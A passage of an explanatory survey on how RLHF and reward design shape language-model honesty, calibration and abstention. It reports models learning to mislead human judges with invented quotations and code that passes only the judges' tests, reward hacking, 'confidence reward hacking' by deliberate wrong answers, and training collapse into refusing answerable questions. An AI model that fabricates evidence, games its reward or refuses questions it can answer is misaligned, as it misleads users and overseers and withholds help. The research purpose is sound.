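The second grader also rewards the model little for learning more. If the model's chance of being right rose from 10% to 50%, approval would rise only from 66.5% to 72.5%. If the model instead learned to word its wrong answers so that the grader approved 75% of them, approval would reach 75.5%.

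Scott Emmons, an AI safety researcher, described a general version of this problem in Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. He and his co-authors study a person who sees only part of what an AI system does and has to estimate how well it did. The estimate can be written as

estimate = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

RLHF maximises the annotators' estimate of how good a model's behaviour is. If the trained model gets a higher estimate than the best possible behaviour would, but has a lower true value, then the annotators either overestimate it more or underestimate it less than they would the best behaviour. Emmons calls the first case deceptive inflation, as when a model invents a source for a false claim. He compares it to a child who sweeps dirt under the couch instead of cleaning. He calls the second overjustification, as when a model pads a correct answer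 with unwanted evidence. In this case, the child keeps carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents notice the cleaning.

Neither definition requires the system to understand what the person believes. Trial and error is enough, as long as training rewards whatever raises the estimate.

### Wrong answers that convinced more people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. In one task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, taken from the QuALITY dataset, and argue for its choice. The other task used programming problems from APPS, which have an average of 34 tests each that a correct program must pass.

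The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for each task, then trained both models further by reinforcement learning. For QuALITY, they used two reward models. A task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For APPS, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

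They then hired 35 people to judge the QuALITY answers and ten to judge the APPS programs. The QuALITY judges were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and had three minutes per question with the passage in front of them. The APPS judges were students who knew Python, and they had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each group judged answers to 250 questions without knowing which answers were produced before reinforcement learning and which after.

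| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more likely to be correct than before. On QuALITY, judges also became completely certain of more wrong answers. These judges used the full three minutes in both cases, and the APPS judges spent slightly longer on the later programs, so the judges had not become careless.

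With the task-specific reward model, judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than a coin toss would be, partly because the scoring counted an unsure judge as rejecting the answer. If about half the answers were right, *J*, the measure of a checker's usefulness introduced earlier, is 1 − 2 × 0.585 = −0.17, and further training on these judges' verdicts would probably make the model less accurate.

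Wen and colleagues also compared answers from before and after reinforcement learning. The QuALITY model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence before training, and the evidence it invented afterwards was more persuasive. In a question about open-access journals, the trained model backed the wrong answer with a made-up quotation full of economic figures, and a judge agreed because the "statement and statistics" supported it. On an APPS problem, the trained model's program passed all the tests its judge had written but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program from before training had passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the judge's first test.

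As a control, the researchers trained models by rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy improved, and the judges' approval of wrong answers rose much less. So reinforcement learning itself was not the problem, which supports Goldberg and Schulman's proposal for cases where the reward tracks the truth.

### The story the reward model never saw

Wen and colleagues described their training as standard, and called the result unintended sophistry because they had not intended the models to mislead anyone. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this. They accept that optimising for human approval can give models an incentive to mislead, but argue that flaws in the experiment greatly exaggerated the effect.

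They had planned to build on the work, and at first reproduced its training results on QuALITY with the general reward model. The reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. This is called reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Then they noticed that each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. Even before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B 88.5% of the time.

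This may be because the code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, so the model saw only the beginning. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each shortened story still contained enough information to answer the question. It judged that 88.6% of the stories in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set did not. GPT-4o had answered over 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so these estimates are probably close.

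The reward models had even less information. During reinforcement learning, both received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the story. The task-specific one was also trained without the stories. A reward model that lacks the story can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, and can only score how plausible an argument sounds.

Chandna and colleagues tested whether this mattered by giving the full story to both the model and the general reward model. They replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, which can process much longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to emphasise checking evidence against the story.

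Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during reinforcement learning, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. The reward rose too, so there was no sign of reward hacking. A training curve in another version of the re-examination shows accuracy rising from 36% to 70%. Unfinished answers may partly explain the lower starting point, since 36% is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

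### When withholding the story did not bring reward hacking back

Chandna and colleagues then withheld the information again but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But reward hacking did not return, which contradicts their summary's claim that missing information was entirely responsible for it in the original experiment. The new model or the new instructions must also have mattered, but the researchers did not test the two separately.

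Chandna and colleagues defined reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy, which also limits what this result means. If a model can't find out the answer, its accuracy on a two-way choice starts near 50% and has little room to fall, but its arguments for wrong answers could still become more convincing. Only human judges could show whether that happened, and the researchers did not repeat the human study.

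They also reran only one of the three settings. The task-specific reward model was missing the same information, so the same objection applies to its results. The programming result is harder to dismiss. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The reward for programming came from tests that many faulty programs pass, and the judges relied on similar tests.

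Wen and colleagues reply in that other version that they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to represent people who lack time to check a long text. They add that popular training software often cuts inputs short, and that they never rewarded deception directly.

The first point is partly convincing. At 250 words a minute, reading a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes, and the human judges had three minutes. But the judges could at least search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The reply also doesn't explain why the model being trained should not have the story, and the paper had not described either restriction as part of the design.

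The original QuALITY experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers try to give the model and the reward model the information they need. It is a much better example of training on questions that neither the model nor its grader can answer. Then the model can't earn more reward by being right more often, but it can still learn what a convincing answer looks like. In the experiment, the model learned to support its guesses with invented evidence.

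The corrected experiment supports the other half of the argument. Once the reward model could compare an answer with the story, reinforcement learning made the trained model more accurate, even though the reward model had learned from general chat preferences rather than correct answers to these questions. Kang and colleagues' conservative reward models, which might also discourage a model from making things up, depend on accurate grades too.

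### Confident wording and the penalty for hedging

Graders who can't check a claim may rely on how it is worded. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to make some answers sound authoritative and others cautious. Crowdworkers looked for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers for comparison.

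The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without special instructions, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers excluded refusals from this comparison, so a dislike of refusals alone does not explain why the crowdworkers distrusted cautious answers.

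Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Some of this correlation may be justified, since a good answer can also sound more assertive. But in a separate test, factual errors lowered ratings much less than refusing a reasonable request did. Annotators who grade this way teach a model that saying "I don't know" is a worse mistake than saying something false.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people mark down hedging but do not favour emphatic confidence. In public datasets of human preferences, hedges such as "I think" appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts. The difference for hedges is small, and some of it may be justified, because writers are more likely to hedge when they are wrong.

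A second test avoids that problem by varying only the wording. The researchers gave a public reward model questions about the capitals of countries, with answers that opened in different ways. Plain openings scored an average of 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. A model trained on these scores would score highest by stating every answer plainly, whether or not it knew the capital.

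Zhou and colleagues also compared models from different stages of training. The base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the versions trained with RLHF did the opposite. GPT-3 still used more hedges after supervised fine-tuning, which suggests the change came with RLHF. However, the comparison covered only two model families. The instructions annotators receive probably matter too, since OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT had apparently rewarded too much hedging.

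Plain statements can mislead readers as much as emphatic ones do. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw the opening words of answers to hard questions about capitals and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on answers with plain or emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time, and on those with hedged openings about 10%. A model that stops hedging therefore makes its fabrications more believable, even if it never claims to be certain.

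### Calibration after training

Graders' preference for unhedged statements should make a model's wording less well calibrated. The probabilities the model assigns to its answers can also become less accurate, for a reason unrelated to what graders prefer.

In the earlier example of the district capitals, the model is right 60% of the time if it always names the likelier town and 52% of the time if it samples its answers. Even a perfect grader who rewards only correct answers therefore trains it to give that town a probability of nearly 100%. The model becomes more accurate but much less well calibrated.

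The 2026 paper *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites OpenAI's finding that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when they improve accuracy. It says that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, and reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own guess as evidence.

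Other recent work suggests that preference training is only part of the cause. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that researchers have found overconfidence in pretrained models too. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested several model families on mathematics and measured their expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups. A model that is 90% confident in every answer but right only 60% of the time has an error of 0.3. Every model tested had an error above 0.3, mainly because of overconfidence, and reinforcement learning on answers a program can check made it worse.

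These results concern checkable mathematics, so they can't show how much calibration suffers when annotators grade claims they cannot verify. They do show that accurate grading alone would not fix calibration, because rewarding a model for being right doesn't necessarily reward it for reporting its confidence honestly.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes adding a penalty equal to the distance between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. This penalty would encourage overconfidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for stating 70% confidence, but only 0.3 for stating 100%. Squaring the distance fixes this, since the average penalty is then 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.3 for stating 100%.

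Either penalty requires knowing whether the answer was right. The paper acknowledges that correct labels are usually unavailable for open-ended answers, and suggests using agreement between repeated answers or between several models instead. Like a majority vote, this fails when the models make the same mistake.

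## Rewarding a model for saying it does not know

A model that has been taught to say "I don't know" may still guess. Kang and colleagues' models abstained when there was no penalty for abstaining, and guessed when the penalty was the same as for a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the tests developers use to compare models penalize abstaining as much as a wrong answer.

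### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *q* of being right, answering earns *q* points on average and abstaining earns none. Even randomly guessing somebody's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores more on average than saying "I don't know". When Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

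Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests, including Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, which asks models to fix faults in software. Nine of them give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades chat answers on a ten-point scale, and the grading instructions may still lead it to score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. The researchers conclude that adding more tests for hallucination will not help much while the tests that matter most to developers reward guessing.

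Vempala, who co-wrote this work, called it "entirely theoretical" in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Georgia Tech's notice *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations* announces a *Nature* article of that title by the same four researchers.

Some errors arise in pretraining, before test scores can influence the model. Kalai and colleagues show that a model which rarely generates false statements could also serve as a good classifier of true and false ones. They prove that if a base model's probabilities fit its training text well, its error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot classify them without having seen them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays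 wrong, even if every statement in the text is true. The result does not cover a model that abstains instead of matching its training text. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, therefore says that hallucinations are not inevitable.

### Setting the price of a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

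*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

Answering scores above zero on average only if *q*, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9. At 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2. A model with an 80% chance of being right would gain an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering at a threshold of 0.75, but would lose an average of one point at 0.9.

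Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several national exams in India and the United States have used. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty should appear in each question, which makes the marking scheme an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, no single model is best, because a model that often abstains does better under a high penalty and one that usually answers does better under a low penalty. With an open rubric, one model can adjust to each penalty and do best under all of them. The penalties can then be fairly arbitrary, which matters because the harm from an error depends on who is asking and why.

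With an open rubric, models also don't have to give a numerical confidence for everything they say. Testers can compare a model's error rates at different thresholds to check whether it abstains when it should. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. They acknowledge that three marks are too few for long answers, which can contain several errors of different seriousness.

### Whether a model has anything to go on

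A reward can teach a model when to abstain only if something inside the model indicates how likely it is to be right. Schulman thought models have such a signal for simple questions, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on it.

Researchers gave four models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each. They recorded each model's probability for its chosen answer, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, abstaining. The models tended to abstain on questions where their earlier confidence had been low. Confidence affected abstention roughly ten times as much as other factors, such as the question's topic. Gemma also abstained less when the researchers strengthened the pattern of internal activity linked to high confidence, and more when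 they weakened it.

This is good evidence that models can use confidence to decide whether to answer. However, the instructions said that some questions might have no correct option, when every question had one, so a model might have abstained because it rejected all four options. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, so a model that has a confidence signal may not act on it.

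### From "I don't know" labels to three-valued rewards

R-Tuning (2024) is a supervised fine-tuning method that finds the training questions a model cannot answer and replaces their labels with "I don't know", much as Gekhman and colleagues did in their experiment on forgetting. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with a version of R-Tuning in which they sampled 256 answers to each question and changed the label if none was correct.

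TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5. Wei and colleagues compared it with a reward that gives −1 for either abstaining or answering wrongly. The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without access to documents.

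| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
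| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Two-valued reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

With the two-valued reward, both models gave more right answers, but they also gave more wrong ones because they almost entirely stopped abstaining. This is what Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. With TruthRL, Llama's share of wrong answers fell by 33 percentage points, and its share of right answers fell by only about one point. Qwen's share of right answers fell by four points, and it abstained on more than two-thirds of the questions.

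R-Tuning also made the models more cautious, but it reduced the number of right answers much more. One difference is that its labels record what the model could answer before training. In TruthRL, the reward depends on the answers the model gives during training, so as the model gets better at a question, answering it earns more reward on average.

### How a model learns to refuse everything

The same three-valued reward can teach a model to abstain too often. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Abstentions rose quickly while right answers declined. With small batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

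The cause is how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

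Suppose a model answers a question wrongly seven times, for a reward of −1 each, and abstains once, for a reward of 0. The rewards average −0.875 with a standard deviation of about 0.33, so the abstention gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong answer gets about −0.38. Training therefore pushes the model towards abstaining, which is reasonable for this question. But Gao and colleagues found that early in training, most of the groups that influence abstention were like this one. The model becomes more inclined to abstain in general before it has had a chance to find answers it could have given. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards equal the average and every advantage is zero, so the group does not move the model back towards answering.

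Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why hard questions can lead a model to stop answering easy ones. Suppose half the training questions are easy, and the model gets 94% of them right but only 10% of the rest. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, answering everything earns 0.52 − 0.48 × 3 = −0.92 points per question. Answering only the easy half would earn 0.38, and abstaining on everything earns 0.

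Training first makes the model abstain more often, even on easy questions, because the same parameters influence its decision on every question. The average reward rises from −0.92 towards 0, so a developer watching the reward would see steady improvement while the model gradually stopped answering.

The easy questions push the model back toward answering, but this push weakens as answers become rare. If the model answers with probability *a*, the push from each question is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which should prevent this kind of collapse. However, Che and colleagues prove that the effect of the usual penalty is scaled by the same factor and so fades at the same rate.

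The researchers tested this explanation on Qwen2.5 1.5B, using a mixture of trivia questions on which answering everything would lose points. The model's first token either signaled that it would answer or was a refusal. On 500 separate questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed only the rewards for the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. This is strong evidence that the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

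One run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. The model answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps, then recovered on most of the questions it could answer. Collapse is therefore not always permanent, but few developers would wait that long for a run that seemed to have stopped improving.

Discarding the groups with identical rewards and sampling new ones does not solve the problem. Those groups had no effect on the model, so leaving them out does not change the average direction of learning per sampled answer, and the remaining groups still favour abstaining.

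In Che and colleagues' theory, collapse happens only if answering every question would lose points on average. That may explain why TruthRL worked for Wei and colleagues, particularly where the model had documents to consult. Llama got only 38.7% of Gao and colleagues' test questions right before training, so answering all of them would have lost points under TruthRL's reward. The condition may be common. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 test of hard factual questions in which at least 33 of more than 36 public models lost more points than they gained, even with a penalty of only 1.

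### Learning the answers before learning to abstain

Gao and colleagues propose KARL, a method that bases the reward for each answer on the group of answers the model gives to the same question. If at least one answer in the group is right, a right answer earns +1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn −1. If none is right, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1. The model therefore has no reason to abstain on a question it can sometimes answer, and the estimate of what it can answer stays current as it improves.

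KARL's reward alone still made the model too cautious, so training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use KARL's reward and the other half use a simple reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else. Under the simple reward, a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions produces no update, which removes the early push towards abstaining. In the second stage, every question uses KARL's reward.

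| Results on Natural Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Simple reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no further training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Simple reward | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| TruthRL's reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
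| KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

KARL preserved many more right answers than TruthRL's reward, but it also left more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues rank it higher on a reliability score that penalizes frequent abstention. Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5 subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Under that rule, KARL scores 26.0 to TruthRL's 23.4 for Llama, but 2.1 to 6.8 for Qwen. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, TruthRL's reward scores higher for both models. KARL is therefore a good way to prevent collapse, but a developer who wants very few errors might prefer the more cautious model.

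The opposite collapse can also happen. When Gao and colleagues used only the simple reward in the first stage, Llama completely stopped abstaining. The second stage could not restore the behaviour, because a model that never abstains never earns a reward for it, as Goldberg had anticipated.

### Scoring the confidence a model states

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is. The user, or a program, can then discard answers below a chosen confidence. In 2025 Damani and colleagues proposed a reward for this, called RLCR. As *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* gives it, an answer with stated confidence *c* earns

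1 − (1 − *c*)² if it is right, and −*c*² if it is wrong.

The squared terms form a proper scoring rule, like the squared penalty described earlier, so a model gets the highest average score by stating its true probability of being right.

The extra point for a right answer also removes an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. With the squared terms alone, a model with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 points on average when it states 30%. It could avoid the loss by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0%. With Damani and colleagues' extra point, the honest answer scores 0.09 on average and the deliberate error scores 0. If a developer doubled the weight of the squared terms, the honest answer would score −0.12 on average and the deliberate error would again score higher. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* calls giving deliberate errors in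 this way confidence reward hacking, and reports that models do it selectively on practical datasets when the reward permits it.

The same paper shows how stated confidence relates to Kalai and colleagues' thresholds. Stating 70% confidence amounts to answering at any threshold below 0.7 and abstaining at any higher one. Adding up the model's marks over all thresholds, with a suitable weight for each, gives a proper score. A weight of 2(1 − *t*) at threshold *t* gives exactly Damani and colleagues' reward. Other weights also favour honest confidence, but differ in whether they penalise overconfidence or underconfidence more. The paper's experiments suggest that models tend to err in the direction their reward penalises less.

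Che and colleagues recommend this approach as the remedy for collapse, since a model that must always answer cannot fall silent. Their reward is

α × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²,

where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Apart from a constant, α = 1 gives Damani and colleagues' reward. Che and colleagues argue that α should be greater than 1, because with α = 1 a model that is almost always wrong gains hardly anything from slight improvement. Going from a 0% to a 1% chance of being right raises its average reward by only 0.0001. With α = 2, which they used in their experiments, the same improvement is worth about 0.01.

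Under this reward, the share of questions on which Qwen2.5 1.5B's confidence was above the threshold for answering rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% and 94% on the same measures. But the researchers used a simple probe to read confidence from the model's internal activity, so the results do not show that a model can learn to state that confidence in words. Che and colleagues cite evidence that stated confidence reflects more how committed a model is to its answer than whether the answer is right.

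### Letting the user choose the threshold

Kalai and colleagues proposed a model that answers or abstains according to a confidence threshold given in its instructions. Stated confidence does not quite do this because it leaves the decision to abstain to somebody else, and neither does TruthRL, because it fixes the threshold during training. An earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put a target *p* in each prompt and used the penalty *p*/(1 − *p*), but the trained model behaved almost the same whatever the target.

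*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the earlier group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, the penalty for a wrong answer was 1. If it were 9, the average reward would fall to −7.875 and the standard deviation would rise to about 2.98, but the abstention's advantage would still be 2.65. The division cancels the effect of the penalty's size whenever a group contains only two kinds of reward. Groups with all three kinds were rare and became rarer during training, so the model received almost no information about what the target meant.

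Che and colleagues derived a similar result for models that have begun to abstain on nearly everything. A group then rarely contains more than one answer, and that answer gets an advantage if right or an equally large disadvantage if wrong, whatever the penalty. Training so favours answering if the model is right more than half the time, even if the developer intended a threshold of 0.9.

He and colleagues' method, RLEC, subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation. This lets the size of the penalty affect learning, but it also makes high targets dominate, since the penalty is 9 for a target of 0.9 and 99 for 0.99. They therefore multiply all the rewards by (1 − *p*)^*b*:

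- (1 − *p*)^*b* for a right answer
- 0 for abstaining
- −*p*(1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1) for a wrong answer

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change when answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know". During training, *b* rises from 0 to 1, so the model first gets a strong signal about the targets and then a more stable one. At *b* = 1 and *p* = 0.9, the reward is 0.1 for a right answer and −0.9 for a wrong one.

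The researchers trained Qwen3 models on 30,000 questions from mathematics and HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied texts. They tested targets from 0 to 0.9 on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its remaining answers rose from about 68% to 81%. Changing the target had little effect on the results of TruthRL and Explicit Risk Thresholding.

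With the 30-billion-parameter model, RLEC's accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 0.1 percentage points across all questions combined, compared with 2.5 points for RLCR. Its average score across targets was also better, at 0.261 compared with 0.236. With the 4-billion-parameter model, RLEC's accuracy was closer to the target, but RLCR's score was higher. Neither method much reduced the models' ability to answer when the researchers required an answer to every question.

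RLEC did poorly on obscure facts, which those averages don't show. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, the larger model was right only 8.3% of the time when it had to answer everything. Its accuracy fell short of the target by 37 points on average, almost as far as that of a model trained only to be right. RLEC made it abstain more often, but the answers it still gave must have been hardly more accurate. It scored −0.132, while always abstaining would have scored 0. The training questions may be partly responsible. They covered mathematics and reading, where a model can often judge an answer by how well its reasoning went, and recalling an obscure fact may not offer the same clues.

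RLEC trains a model to choose between answering and abstaining, the arrangement Che and colleagues warn against, yet the model did not collapse. This may be because answering every prompt would not have lost points on average. One in ten training prompts had a target of 0, so a wrong answer had no penalty, and many others had low targets.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these rewards are based on comparing answers with a key. Abstaining earns the same score under Kalai and colleagues' rule whether the key is right or wrong, but a right answer can lose points if the key is wrong. Mistakes in the key therefore make abstaining look better than it is.

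Suppose the threshold is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, and a model is right 90% of the time. If the answer key is perfect, answering earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average. If 30% of the key's answers are wrong, at random, and never match the model's, the model agrees with the key 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the time, and answering earns 0.63 − 0.37 × 3 = −0.48 points on average. The model then scores best by abstaining on questions it usually gets right.

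If a fraction *r* of the keys are wrong in this way, answering pays only when

*q*(1 − *r*) > *t*, or *q* > *t*/(1 − *r*).

With 10% of keys wrong, a nominal threshold of 0.75 becomes a real one of 0.83. With 20% wrong, it becomes 0.94. Once the error rate *r* exceeds 1 − *t*, a model should abstain even when it is certain and right. This happens above an error rate of 25% for a threshold of 0.75, and above only 10% for a threshold of 0.9. Expert-written keys have had more errors than that. Developers are likely to want high thresholds in fields such as medicine, where annotators also find the answers hard to check.

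The penalty that discourages guessing also makes training much more sensitive to the annotators' mistakes than it is under ordinary right-or-wrong marking. With ordinary marking, the model in the example would earn 0.63 points for answering and none for abstaining, so it would keep answering.

Wrong answer keys could also set off the collapse that Che and colleagues describe. If a model is right on 80% of its training questions and the penalty is 3 points for each wrong answer, answering every question earns 0.2 points on average. If 10% of the keys are wrong and never match the model's answers, the average falls to −0.12, which meets the condition for collapse.

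These calculations assume that the model learns whatever earns the most reward, which may not happen in real training. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also protect the first model somewhat once it rarely answered, because the break-even point would then be about 50% and the key marks its answers right 63% of the time. Wei et al., Gao et al. and He et al. all train against keys they treat as correct, so their results give little evidence of how large the effect would be in practice.

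A developer who knew that 30% of the keys were wrong could compensate by lowering the threshold to 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525, which means setting the penalty at about 1.1. The correction is easier if the model states its confidence, because the developer can make it after training. The model in the example would learn to state 63%, its chance of agreeing with the key, and the developer could divide that by 0.7 to get the true 90%. Both corrections have the same limits as Natarajan's corrected loss. If the wrong keys are concentrated in one subject that the model can recognise, it will abstain or state low confidence mainly in that subject.

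The result is different when annotators share a false belief that the model can predict. Suppose that 80% of the keys for a type of medical question repeat a myth and 20% give the truth. With a penalty of 3, repeating the myth earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, telling the truth earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, and abstaining earns 0. The model does best by repeating the myth, and a proper scoring rule would train it to do so with 80% confidence. If only 70% of the keys repeated the myth, repeating it would earn −0.2 and the model would do best by abstaining. The penalty therefore protects against a myth only if enough annotators disagree with it.

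The training methods respond differently to a wrong key, depending on whether the model ever produces the false answer in it.

| Method | The model never gives the key's false answer | The model sometimes gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | Learns nothing from the question | Learns the false answer |
| R-Tuning | Learns to say "I don't know" | Learns the false answer |
| TruthRL | Learns to abstain | Learns the false answer, with abstaining second best |
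| KARL's own reward | Learns to abstain | Learns the false answer, with abstaining no better than the truth |
| RLCR | Learns to state low confidence | Learns the false answer and higher confidence in it |

R-Tuning offers some protection in the first case, because ordinary supervised fine-tuning would have trained the model on the false answer. KARL is the most vulnerable in the second case, because it treats one match with the answer key as proof that the model can answer the question, and then penalises abstaining as heavily as an error. If the key marks a medical myth as correct, and the model usually gives the true answer, occasionally repeats the myth, and sometimes says it is unsure, KARL would reward only the myth.

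## Supervising answers to questions no annotator can settle

The rewards for abstaining all depend on an answer key, so somebody has to know the answers. When nobody does, annotators may still be able to rule out an option, judge between two arguments, or answer easier questions. If they can't do any of these, developers can check whether a model's answers agree with each other, or let a later event or a computer program settle the question.

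### Specialists who can rule an answer out

A cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be certain that the problem is not heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses judgements like this, which it calls complementary labels, to estimate a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

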